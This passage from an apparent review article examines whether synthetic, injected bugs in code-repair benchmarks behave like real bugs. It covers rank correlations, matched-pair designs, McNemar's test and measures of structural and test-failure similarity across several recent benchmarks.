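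The complexity figures are also evidence against the explanation that rewriting made the programs realistically complex. The rewritten ClassEval programs had a relative complexity of only 0.28, but models repaired them about as rarely as they fixed real issues. Either code complexity is not the main reason real issues are hard, or the two kinds of task are hard for different reasons.

### Equal averages allow any ranking

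The invented benchmark P had the same average as the real benchmark but ranked the models in reverse, and the averages could also match with any other ranking. In the next table, four invented models have real resolve rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The same four scores appear on each of the three invented synthetic benchmarks, but they belong to different models.

| Model | Real issues | Benchmark R | Benchmark S | Benchmark T |
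|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| F | 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| G | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| H | 40% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| rho with real issues | | 1 | 0 | -1 |

There are 24 ways to assign the four scores to the four models. All of them give the same average, 25%, and the same spread, but only one puts all four models in the right order. A match in average and spread therefore doesn't show that the order is right.

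Something similar happened with ClassEval, where the averages on rewritten programs and real issues differed by only three points. The three strongest models averaged 33.7% on the rewritten programs and 51.7% on real issues, while the other ten averaged 16.7% and 7.3%. The rewritten programs were harder than real issues for the strong models and easier for the weaker ones, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the overall averages. If the researchers had tested only the three strongest models, the average on ClassEval would have been 18 points lower than on real issues.

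For individual models, the rewritten ClassEval score differed from the real score by 15.1 points on average. Guessing 17.6% for every model, without using GeneBench, would have given an average error of 15.7 points.

Chen and colleagues don't report how well the rankings agree, but their scores are enough to calculate it.

| Repair test | rho with real issues, 13 models | 95% interval | rho without the three strongest models |
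|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, original | 0.41 | -0.20 to 0.79 | -0.31 |
| HumanEval, rewritten | 0.57 | 0.01 to 0.86 | 0.09 |
| ClassEval, original | 0.28 | -0.34 to 0.73 | -0.33 |
| ClassEval, rewritten | 0.26 | -0.36 to 0.72 | -0.29 |

Rewriting raised the correlation for HumanEval and left it almost unchanged for ClassEval, but 13 models are too few to show whether rewriting makes a benchmark better at ranking. ClassEval's average was much closer to the real benchmark's than HumanEval's was, but its ranking agreed less well with the real one. For example, GPT-4o and WizardCoder-33B both scored 21.0% on the rewritten classes, but GPT-4o fixed 47.9% of the real issues and WizardCoder-33B fixed 7.4%.

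Most of the agreement that does exist comes from the gap between the three strongest models and the other ten, which any test of general ability would probably show. Among those ten, GeneBench scores were little or no help in predicting which models would fix more issues.

Part of that failure comes from noise in the real scores. Each of those ten models fixed between 0 and 16 of the 94 issues, so two or three lucky repairs could move a model several places. SemCoder and WizardCoder-15B fixed none, and the researchers think this is because their context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) were too short for real files. Without those two, the correlation across the remaining eleven models rises to 0.68 for rewritten HumanEval and 0.36 for rewritten ClassEval. A larger set of real issues might show even better agreement. But the table can't support the claim that GeneBench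 makes new real-world benchmarks unnecessary.

### Breakpoint and adjustable difficulty

Hariharan and colleagues built Breakpoint for a different purpose, to let testers control the difficulty of repair tasks. It contains 930 tasks from 30 Python projects, each with at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub. In some tasks, the model has to rewrite a deleted function whose location it knows. In others, another language model, o4-mini, has planted a bug, and the tested model sees the failing tests but has to find the faulty function itself.

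The leading models of early 2025, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7, solved up to 55% of the easiest tasks and none of the hardest. Planting several bugs in functions close together in the chain of calls lowered success rates the most. With four bugs, o4-mini solved no tasks, even though it could use its search and reading tools 32 times and test repairs eight times.

For the deletion tasks, Hariharan and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with each property of a task. They looked at two properties, the number of lines of code in the deleted function and its harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a function is connected to the rest of the program. The formula in their main text is

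H(f) = Σ 1/dist(f′, f)

where dist(f′, f) is the smallest number of calls it takes to get from another function f′ to f. Functions that can't reach f add nothing. A function called directly by ten others therefore scores at least 10. (Their appendix defines the measure the other way round, by the functions that f can reach. That version would describe a function that coordinates many others, so the two definitions suggest different reasons for a task to be hard.)

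The odds of a successful repair were 55% lower for a function one standard deviation longer than average, and 20% lower for a function one standard deviation more central than average. A model with a 50% chance of repairing an average function would have a 31% chance on the longer function and a 44% chance on the more central one.

The deleted function's length and its centrality in the program both had statistically significant effects on difficulty, but centrality added little to the regression once length was included. McFadden's R², a measure of fit that is 0 when the predictors are useless, was 0.216 with length alone, 0.183 with centrality alone, and 0.221 with both.

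Neither property clearly predicted how hard the task was when models had to find a planted bug. Finding the bug was often the obstacle. Once a model had identified a faulty function, it completed the repair 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers also tried eight tasks themselves and solved them all, in 4 to 30 minutes each. They found single hidden bugs easier than deleted functions. These results don't establish how hard Breakpoint is for people in general, because eight tasks are too few and the solvers had designed the benchmark.

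Hariharan and colleagues didn't compare Breakpoint with any other benchmark, but their results show that a synthetic benchmark's average score can be made to match the average on real issues without making its tasks more realistic. Suppose a model repairs 55% of the easiest tasks and none of the hardest. On a benchmark with 32% easiest tasks and 68% hardest tasks, it will average 17.6%, exactly the average that Chen and colleagues found on real issues. If no model can solve the hardest tasks, including them doesn't change the models' ranking either.

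Microsoft instead defends BugPilot's accidental bugs as more similar to the ones people make, which could be true whether the bugs are easy or hard.

Adjustable difficulty is still useful because it lets testers keep scores away from 0% and 100%. Researchers could also use it to check whether the properties that make Breakpoint tasks hard make the real issues in SWE-bench hard for the same models. If long functions caused trouble in one benchmark but not the other, that would be a specific difference that comparing average scores could not reveal.

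The way a tester makes tasks harder may also affect the ranking. The tasks o4-mini solved tended to involve longer functions than those GPT-4o solved, but the two sets did not differ significantly in centrality. By contrast, giving o4-mini more tool uses and attempts helped it mostly with central functions. So if one benchmark used long functions and another used central ones, o4-mini's lead over GPT-4o could be larger on the long functions even if the two benchmarks had the same average score.

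## Matched comparisons of injected and real bugs

Average scores also depend on the code, the size of the bugs and the wording of the task, so comparing them can't show whether injected bugs are themselves easier or harder to find than real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested how well five models found the bugs in 100 mutants and 50 real bug-fix changes. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were genuine with the share of genuine problems that were reported. The best model scored 0.847 on the mutants and 0.066 on the real changes.

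But the median mutant task was 5 lines long and the median real one was 117. Splitting the results by length doesn't help, because no mutant task exceeded 40 lines and only two of the real changes were under 50. The answer keys differed too. For a real change, a script marked the blocks that the fix had removed or altered, which could include tidying unrelated to the bug.

A matched comparison puts an injected bug and a real bug into the same code and makes the two tasks as alike as possible in everything else.

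### Building a pair

Any collection of real fixes with tests, such as Defects4J or SWE-bench, can supply material for a matched comparison. Suppose the history of the shop's website contains a fix for the bug that ignored zero-star ratings. Undoing the fix brings back the real bug, and breaking the corrected function in some other way creates the injected one. The rest of the project is identical in both versions, so differences between projects can't explain a difference in scores. The fix should also be newer than the models' training data. Otherwise a model may remember the published fix for the real bug, while the injected bug has no published fix to remember.

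The injected bug and the real bug should require changes that are about equally large and equally scattered, because size affects difficulty for both kinds of bug. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) uses measurable properties of 45,769 tasks to predict which ones an agent would solve. Given one solved and one unsolved task, the method rated the solved one as easier 86% of the time. The most useful properties were how fragmented the correct change was and how large the repository was. Most of the tasks came from SWE-smith, so some of this may reflect differences between synthetic and historical tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that agents at the time resolved fewer than 10% of issues whose human fix touched three or more files or more than 100 lines. A single mutant can match only the smallest fixes. For larger ones,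 the researcher has to combine several mutants or have a model write the bug.

The next things to match are the failing tests, because they give the solver clues and determine which repairs pass. The zero-star bug fails one of the shop's three tests. The `<=` mutant fails two, so the mutant that changes `minimum=3` to `minimum=2`, which fails one, is a better match. Both bugs need the test suite from after the real fix, because the developers' earlier tests usually missed the real bug. The solver should see the failing tests for both bugs or for neither.

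The bug reports also need to be matched. *BenchChecker* (2026), an assessment of bug-fixing benchmarks, finds that models fix bugs more easily when the issue text includes an input that triggers the bug or a hint at the solution. A user's report may include neither, while a language model that writes a report after seeing the code change can easily include both. One remedy is to have the same model write both reports from the same kinds of information, then repeat the test on the real bug with its original report to measure the effect of the wording.

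A very complete description causes a different problem, because the solver can ignore the broken code and write the function from scratch. Whether the bug was injected or real then can't affect the result. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) tested for this with code that describes computer chips. Six models were given either a specification with a faulty implementation or the specification alone. Claude Opus 4.6 produced correct code 51.6% of the time with both and 70.0% with only the specification. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 46.5% and 38.0%. A matched study of repair should include a run without the buggy code, to show how much of the score a model can get by writing the function from scratch.

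Someone then has to check the oracle, preferably without knowing which bugs are injected. If faulty tests are more common in one half, their effect on the results will look like a difference between the bugs. Zhu and Ranawat found a case in which changing the marking reversed a result. On 79 repair tasks, giving GPT-5.5 the specification seemed to lower its success rate from 75.9% to 64.6%. When the simulator ignored the first clock cycle, during which some circuits have not yet settled into a defined state, the specification raised the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%.

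Finally, the same models must attempt both the injected and the real bugs, in the same agent and with the same limits on steps and time. Several attempts at each bug are better than one, because results can vary between attempts. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, one model attempted each task an average of 4.8 times, and on 17.7% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

A benchmark shouldn't test the model that wrote its bugs. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) caution in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* that models may recognise and repair bugs more easily when similar models wrote them. Results in *SWE-at-Scale* partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 56.0% of the bugs it had planted by editing functions, but only 35.8% and 40.2% of those planted by two other models. It had no such advantage with bugs made by rewriting whole functions.

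If a benchmark's bugs are typically one line long and real ones aren't, matching on size removes part of what makes the benchmark unrealistic. A matched study also has to discard real fixes that no injected bug can match, probably the large and awkward ones, so its result applies only to the bugs that remain. To evaluate the benchmark as published, researchers would have to run the unmatched comparison too.

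### McNemar's test and the number of pairs

McNemar's test, which Liu and colleagues used to compare leaderboard entries, also suits matched pairs of bugs. It ignores pairs in which the model solves both bugs or neither. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model solves only the injected bug, and c the number in which it solves only the real one. If origin makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and

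(b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, researchers calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead.

Suppose a model solves only the injected bug in 30% of pairs and only the real one in 20%. Writing p and q for these shares, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) is

(1.96√(p + q) + 0.84√(p + q − (p − q)²))² / (p − q)²

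which comes to about 390. If the model also solves both bugs in 30% of pairs, the expected results are:

| | Real bug solved | Real bug not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bug solved | 117 | 117 |
| Injected bug not solved | 78 | 78 |

The test statistic is 39²/195, or 7.8, well above 3.84.

In this example, pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed, because success on one bug is unrelated to success on its partner. The model solves 60% of the injected bugs and 50% of the real ones, and it solves both bugs in 30% of pairs, which is 60% of 50%. If the shared code largely determines whether a model succeeds, the model will solve only one of the two bugs in fewer pairs. If it solves only the injected bug in 15% of pairs and only the real bug in 5%, instead of 30% and 20%, the gap is still ten points but 155 pairs are enough. A smaller gap requires far more pairs. If those shares are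 27.5% and 22.5%, the gap is five points and the study needs almost 1,570 pairs, about three times the number of issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers should claim that injected bugs are as hard as real ones only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies within a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five points either way. In the example, the interval from 390 pairs extends about seven points on each side of the measured gap, so it would be too wide even if that gap were zero.

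### Mutants and model errors in 42 chip designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared mutants with other bugs in the same chip designs. The code is written in Verilog at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves through a circuit on each clock cycle. A model reads a specification and one module and, without running the module, judges whether it is correct or buggy. The main set has 114 designs, each with one correct module and one buggy one. In 97 of them, the bug is an error that a Qwen2.5-Coder model made when trying to write the module. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs by hand.

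The 12 models Mahmud tested were much more likely to reject correct code than to accept buggy code. On the 114 designs, they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed 59 bugs.

Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module for 42 of the designs with a model's error. Each model judged the real bug, the mutant, and the correct module in both sets of runs. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Mahmud gives for each model.

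| Model | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed | Correct modules rejected, real-bug runs | Correct modules rejected, mutant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
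| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| Total, out of 504 | 28 | 9 | 111 | 104 |

The models missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the mutants (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants. Llama accounts for 13 of the 37 misses, but the other models still missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutants.

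The rejection rate for correct modules barely changed, from 22% to 21%, because the correct modules were the same in both sets. The small differences show how much a model's verdicts vary on identical code. For example, o4-mini rejected six correct modules in one set and three in the other. Most models' gaps between real bugs and mutants are no bigger than that difference, so only the pooled gap deserves much attention.

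Mahmud checked the oracle and found that six of the original 120 designs had "buggy" modules with no logical fault, although a simulator had confirmed that every buggy module failed its tests. Three of the six contained an explicit delay that made their output arrive too late for the test's fast clock. The other three failed because of how the simulator treats the moment before a circuit starts. Under the original labels, a model that rightly called one of these modules correct was scored as missing a bug. The six designs produced half of the misses in the full set (59 of 118).

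They had also falsely made bugs from one specially trained code generator seem especially hard to detect. Most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of these bugs, and all of the apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Two of the six faulty pairs also had a mutant, so without the audit they would have entered the matched comparison and could have added up to 24 false misses to the 28 misses on real bugs.

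### What else could explain the gap

All 42 real bugs in the comparison come from one family of code-generating language models, so they are weak evidence about bugs that people write. A model reviewing another model's code may miss an error because it would have made the same one.

The bugs in each pair share a design and a specification but not the surrounding code. The mutant is the correct reference module with one change, while the real bug is in a module that a generator wrote from scratch. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, while generated code is built to look right. That is plausible, but the correct modules come from a public benchmark, and Mahmud notes that they may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the reference could spot a mutant as a small departure from it without working out what the circuit does. Making each mutation in a correct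 generated module instead would help separate these explanations.

The choice of mutation rules also matters. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The models missed 5.0% of these mutants and only 0.8% of the other mutants, compared with 5.6% of the real bugs in the 42 designs. A benchmark with more of these mutants might have shown almost no gap between injected and real bugs.

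The 504 judgments aren't independent, because 12 models judged the same 42 designs, and if one model misses a bug, others are likely to miss it too. If the results for different models on the same design had a correlation of 0.5, the 504 judgments would contain about as much information as 504/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or 78, independent ones. A gap of this size would then not be statistically significant. All 12 models gave the same verdict on one of the six faulty modules, so two difficult designs could easily account for most of the 19 extra misses. Randomly resampling whole designs, rather than single judgments, would give a fairer margin of error.

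Misses are also an imperfect measure of whether a model found the bug. GPT-4.1 mini called more than half of the correct modules buggy, so it would have flagged many buggy modules without finding the bug. Mahmud had other models check the explanations for every bug caught in the 114 designs, with a person reviewing the doubtful ones, and 94% of the explanations named the actual defect. Llama did much worse, calling 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explaining the bug in only 41%. Comparing correctly explained bugs would be more convincing than comparing verdicts.

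Even a secure result would apply only to review. Repairing a bug in a large project also involves finding it among thousands of files and changing the code without breaking anything, so mutants and real bugs could compare differently there.

### New bugs in the files of SWE-bench Verified

Searches of the preprint literature found no study of ordinary software that follows all the steps above. The closest is in *SWE-at-Scale*, which reversed 13,407 real bug fixes to train a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to turn correct files into buggy ones. A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, trains the model to describe a bug in words before another step puts it into code. To compare these bugs with other kinds, *SWE-at-Scale* planted them in the corrected files that the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified had changed. For the two SWE-smith methods, the bug had to be in the functions or classes that the human fix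 had changed.

The table gives resolve rates for four models. Where the researchers tried several bug writers, it gives the rates on bugs written by Qwen3.5-9B, which wasn't one of the four.

| Source of bugs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real issues | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| SWE-smith, edited functions | 77.8% | 40.2% | 51.6% | 64.9% |
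| SWE-smith, rewritten functions | 70.9% | 38.5% | 48.4% | 72.8% |
| BugPilot | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

Here the injected bugs were harder than the real ones for every model and every method. Mahmud found the opposite, so neither result is safe to generalize.

Some files have no injected bug because five attempts didn't produce a usable one. SWE-at-Scale produced one for 72.6% of the 500 tasks, or 363. That can't explain the gap. Even if all the real issues that Qwen3.8-Flash failed to resolve had been among those 363, it would have resolved 96% of them. (BugPilot is a different matter. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/29, so they probably rest on only 29 tasks.)

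Other differences could explain much of it. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench Verified have been public for years, and models may have memorised some of them. People screened those issues for clarity and fair tests, but a language model wrote the reports for the injected bugs. If a report leaves out something the tests require, a model can fail for that reason alone, and the bug will look harder than it is. The SWE-at-Scale bugs were also somewhat larger, averaging 18.8 changed lines compared with 14.3 for the real ones. Researchers could test two of these explanations by rewriting the real issues' reports with the same language model and putting the injected bugs through the same human screening.

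Some data for a better study already exist. Lalonde and colleagues describe FeedbackEval, a benchmark of 394 Python tasks with 3,736 faulty programs. Some of these programs contain bugs injected by rules, others contain bugs injected by a language model, and the rest are models' failed attempts to solve the tasks. The published results compare kinds of feedback, such as test output and compiler messages, but researchers could use the same data to compare kinds of bug. *Tricky²* (2026) adds bugs by two OpenAI models to 3,043 faulty programs written by people. It leaves the human bugs in place so that researchers can study how the two kinds interact. A matched comparison would instead need the new bugs added to corrected programs, and the original collection has 1,361 corrected programs. However, both datasets contain short programs, not repositories.

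### From a gap to a ranking

To check whether a synthetic benchmark ranks models correctly, researchers need each model's scores on the injected and real bugs, the correlation between the two sets of scores, and a test of whether the gap between them differs from model to model (a model-by-source interaction). A gap between average scores can't show whether the ranking is correct, even when every pair is perfectly matched.

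In Mahmud's figures, the correlation between model rankings on the real-bug and mutant halves depends on the score. Ranked by overall accuracy, the 12 models come out in nearly the same order on both halves (rho = 0.95). But half the judgments in each accuracy score are about the same correct modules, which would make the rankings agree whatever the bugs were like. For missed bugs alone, rho is 0.20, with a 95% interval of about -0.44 to 0.70. This isn't evidence that the rankings disagree, because most models missed so few bugs that one verdict could move them several places.

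The usual test for an interaction fits two statistical models to the individual results. In the simpler one, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are

ability of the model + easiness of the code + effect of injection

where the last term applies only to injected bugs and is the same for every model. The second version gives each model its own effect of injection. If it fits significantly better, the gap differs between models. Log-odds are preferable to percentages because a model that already solves 97% of the real bugs can gain at most three points, however much easier the injected ones are.

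Switching from real to injected bugs can affect models differently without changing their ranking. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) ran three models in the same agent on bugs restored from human changes and on SWE-smith bugs. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the SWE-smith bugs (29.4%, compared with 32.8%), while GPT-5 did better (77.5%, compared with 68.7%). GPT-5 was far ahead on both sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 was second. The two sets came from different projects, so the difference between models could be due to the code instead of the bugs.

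The *SWE-at-Scale* results suggest that models with closer scores can change rank. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came third of the four on real issues but first on SWE-smith's edited functions, 13 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Flash. It also came first on the edited functions from the other two bug writers. But on SWE-at-Scale+ bugs, the four models ranked in the same order as on real issues. The order therefore seems to depend on the injection method, although DeepSeek could also have ranked lower on real issues because the other models had memorized more of the published fixes. The paper does not test for an interaction.

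This test needs more data than comparing averages does. If each model's gap is as noisy as in the 390-pair example, and the models' results are independent, detecting a ten-point difference between two models' gaps takes about 780 pairs, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 3,100.

Real benchmarks also rank models differently from one another, so the correlation between results on injected and real bugs needs to be compared with the correlation between two sets of real bugs. For files that have had two real bugs, researchers can restore each bug separately and compare how the models rank on the first set and on the second.

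## Testing whether injected bugs resemble real ones

Matched comparisons are expensive because several models have to attempt hundreds of pairs of tasks, so many benchmark makers examine the bugs directly instead. They compare which tests fail on injected and real bugs, what the changed code looks like, and whether experienced programmers can tell the two apart.

### Which tests fail

The Ochiai coefficient is a graded alternative to yes-or-no coupling. If M is the set of tests that fail on a mutant and B is the set that fail on a real bug, the coefficient is

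|M ∩ B| / √(|M| × |B|)

where the top line is the number of tests that fail on both. The coefficient is 1 when exactly the same tests fail and 0 when the two sets have no test in common.

In the shop example, the zero-star bug fails only the test with ratings of 0, 4 and 5. The `<=` mutant fails that test and the test with ratings of 4, 5 and 3, so its coefficient is 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71. The mutant that changes `minimum=3` to `minimum=2` fails a different test, so it gets 0. The mutant that multiplies instead of dividing also gets 0.71, although it is a different mistake from `<=`. If the shop adds a test in which three ratings of 5 should average 5.0, both mutants that scored 0.71 fail it and the zero-star bug passes, so their coefficients drop to 1/√3, or 0.58. The coefficient therefore depends on the test suite as well as on the bugs.

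*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the coefficient to evaluate SMART, its method for having language models write mutants of Java methods. SMART splits each method into pieces and shows the model six similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real ones. The researchers also trained the models on 13,760 earlier mutants that bug-exposing tests had caught. They then mutated the corrected code for 1,991 real bugs, 701 from Defects4J and 1,290 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty programs from a contest site. The table compares SMART with two earlier methods, pooling the results of several language models.

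| Method | Mutants caught by a bug-exposing test | Average Ochiai coefficient | Bug-exposing tests that catch a mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 54.9% | 0.384 | 92.6% |
| LLMut | 53.1% | 0.256 | 57.9% |
| LLMorpheus | 52.2% | 0.102 | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues call the first column the coupling rate. They count a mutant as coupled to the real bug if the two share at least one failing test, which is a looser standard than usual. By that standard, a mutant from SMART is hardly more likely to behave like the real bug than one from either older method.

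The other two columns depend heavily on how many mutants a method produces. When LLMut used GPT-4o on the contest programs, it produced only 5.7% of the mutants requested. Bug-exposing tests caught 63% of those mutants, but the average coefficient was only 0.04, probably because bugs without any mutants counted as zero. The comparison is fairer with Qwen2.5-32B, because both methods produced plenty of mutants. SMART averaged 0.29 on Defects4J, compared with 0.25 for LLMut, and 0.50 on the contest programs, compared with 0.43.

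The paper also counts 300 Defects4J bugs for which SMART with Qwen2.5-32B reached a coefficient of at least 0.8. It defines a bug's coefficient as the average over its mutants, but 300 such bugs alone would bring the overall average to at least 0.34, above the reported 0.29. The count probably includes every bug with at least one mutant scoring 0.8 or higher. That would fit the older finding that many real bugs closely match at least one mutant, although most mutants match no known bug.

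Wang and colleagues also tested whether closer resemblance made mutants more useful for ordering tests. On Defects4J, closer resemblance seemed to help. The mutants with the lowest average coefficient (0.06) gave an APFD of 0.57 on the real bugs, while SMART's mutants from Qwen2.5-32B (0.29) gave 0.87. On the contest programs, resemblance made almost no difference. Mutants averaging 0.04 gave an APFD of 0.85, mutants averaging 0.51 gave 0.87, and the best result, 0.88, came from LLMut mutants averaging 0.43. Perhaps so many of the contest tests expose each bug that almost any order works.

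### What the changed code looks like

One simple way to compare injected bugs with real ones is by type. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which describes how to turn collections of working Python code into repair tasks, sorts bugs into 23 types. The default rules of two widely used mutation tools, PIT and mutmut, can produce only 10 of them. For example, the tools have no rule that makes code change a list while looping over it, or call a function that a newer version of a library has removed.

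But a benchmark can include nearly every bug type and still have them in unrealistic proportions. *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,253 short repair tasks in C++, Java and Python. The researchers found counterparts among its bug types for 11 of the 14 types in QuixBugs, a collection from a debugging contest. However, 52% of DebugBench's tasks contain two to four bugs. Another 18% contain a single syntax error, such as a missing colon or an unclosed string, which a compiler or code editor would usually report immediately.

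Varied bugs don't necessarily resemble real ones. When *SWE-at-Scale* generated up to 200 bugs for each of 50 files, the spread of bug types within a file averaged 2.06 bits, about as varied as four equally common types, compared with 1.22 bits, or a little over two types, for SWE-smith's function edits. *SWE-at-Scale* had balanced the types in its training data as far as possible, which makes the bugs less repetitive. But real fixes are not evenly balanced, and logic and interface errors remained the most common types in the training data even after balancing.

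*RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison for Java bugs that crash a program while it runs. Four collections contained 3,202 real bugs, but only 170 pairs of buggy and fixed methods met the researchers' requirements. They gave these pairs to a language model as examples, and it wrote thousands more.

To choose the model, they took 76 real methods that crash by using a missing value, and divided them by complexity into four groups of 19. Each of six candidate models wrote 19 new pairs for each group. The researchers compared the generated methods with the real ones on six structural measures, using Cliff's delta:

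δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the value for a randomly chosen generated method, and Y is the value for a randomly chosen real one. A delta of 0 means neither generated nor real methods tend to have higher values, and 1 or -1 means their values don't overlap at all. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest average absolute delta across measures and groups, at 0.134. DeepSeek and GPT-4o each had 0.206, Claude Sonnet 0.228, Qwen 0.314 and GPT-5 0.320. GPT-5 had the smallest delta of any model on the simplest methods, but its delta grew as complexity increased.

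Chance alone would produce differences of this size, because two random samples of 19 from the same population have an average absolute delta of about 0.15. Even a perfect generator would be expected to score about that. The comparison gives some reason to reject the two worst models, but the gaps among the best four could easily be due to chance.

Eslamloo and Roy chose Claude Opus 4.7 and kept 4,275 of the pairs it wrote. They compared the finished collection with 157 real methods on seven structural measures, including length, nesting and number of inputs, and no delta exceeded 0.09. They acknowledge that this result may be circular because they selected the model for structural similarity, although the selection involved only one of the seven kinds of crash.

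They had left 13 unusually large methods out of that reference set because the model tended to shrink them. When they put the 13 back, the differences became statistically detectable on all seven measures. When an example had more than 25 statements, the generated method typically had only about four fifths as many.

Much of the code missing from the generated methods was unrelated to the bug. Among methods that crash on a missing value, the real ones contained an average of 0.46 casts, which convert a value from one type to another, while the generated ones contained 0.07. Of 85 such comparisons, 11 showed a significant difference, and in all 11 the generated code had less of the construct. The researchers warn that the other 74 can't be taken as matches, because there were few real methods of each kind. If a repair benchmark had the same gap, its bugs might be easier to find because models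 would have less irrelevant code to read.

The structural measures also describe only one method at a time, so even close agreement on them could not reveal that the buggy version of a method is usually shorter than the fixed one. This mattered a great deal in one task, where a model was given both versions of a real method and had to say which was buggy. Choosing the shorter version was right 84.7% of the time, because fixes usually add code. Two small models trained on the generated pairs got 70.4% and 74.8%, but fell to about chance on the 36 real pairs whose fix added no code. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training, got more than 94% of those 36 right.

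### Asking people which bug looks real

In SWE-at-Scale, three software engineers compared each injected bug and its report with a real one from the same setting, and chose the one they would be more likely to meet in practice. The majority chose the injected bug in 55.9% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+, which describes a bug in words before writing it. Bugs from the best set of SWE-smith's rewritten functions were chosen in 51.8% of comparisons, and bugs from its edited functions were chosen substantially less often.

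The engineers chose the injected bug 61.2% of the time. They would have chosen it about half the time if they had seen no difference, so the result suggests that they saw one and thought the injected bugs more typical. But real work also includes odd bugs, which a benchmark made only of typical-looking bugs would leave out.

The paper gives neither the number of comparisons nor a margin of error. If there was one comparison for each task with a usable bug, there were 363 for SWE-at-Scale and 470 for SWE-at-Scale+, and the 95% intervals are about 51% to 61% and 57% to 66%. (A usable bug had to break a test and be more than a trivial change. SWE-at-Scale+ produced one for 94.0% of tasks, compared with 72.6% for SWE-at-Scale, but these usability rates measure how often the methods work, not how realistic the bugs are.)

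The four models' results don't fit the engineers' preference. All four resolved far fewer of the injected tasks than of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers point out that the scores are closer to the models' 24% to 63% on DeepSWE, whose tasks experts wrote to be difficult. The engineers either didn't notice what makes the injected tasks harder than the SWE-bench Verified ones or didn't think it made the bugs less realistic.

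Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each make 420 comparisons between a DebugBench bug and a QuixBugs bug of the same type, choosing the one more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 picked the DebugBench bug 57.1% of the time, and Claude picked it 53.1% of the time. Only GPT-4's result differs from an even split by more than chance would explain, and it may reflect a bias towards its own output, since GPT-4 wrote the DebugBench bugs. The researchers concluded that their bugs did not differ significantly from real ones, but this doesn't follow from either result.

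Human judgments can also depend on how people understand the question. Eslamloo and Roy had two people with Java experience check 170 generated pairs for validity, and one accepted 57.1% while the other accepted 28.2%. They agreed 91% of the time on whether the buggy version could crash as labelled, but only 63% of the time on whether the fix worked. Both thought the question about the fix was whether the fixed method could still crash in the same way anywhere, even for a reason unrelated to the bug. When the researchers asked three language models only whether the fix had removed the particular fault, the models accepted 83% to 86%. Asking people which bug they would be more likely to meet leaves even more room for interpretation.

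### A comparison without natural bugs

The Precise Debugging Benchmark tests whether models fix bugs or just rewrite the code around them. In addition to the pass rate, it measures precision, roughly the share of a model's changed lines that the repair needed. In a pilot with operator-style changes like those that mutation tools make, leading models scored at least 90% on both measures. The benchmark therefore uses bugs written by language models, with up to four combined in one program. On the resulting set of single-line bugs, nine models passed 58% to 79% of the tasks, with a precision of 40% to 72%.

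The pilot is a good reason not to use operator changes to compare leading models, but it doesn't show that the changes were unrealistic. Better bugs explain only part of the later drop in scores. Besides combining bugs, the researchers removed 1,838 of the original 7,589 tasks because at least seven of the nine models had solved them perfectly.

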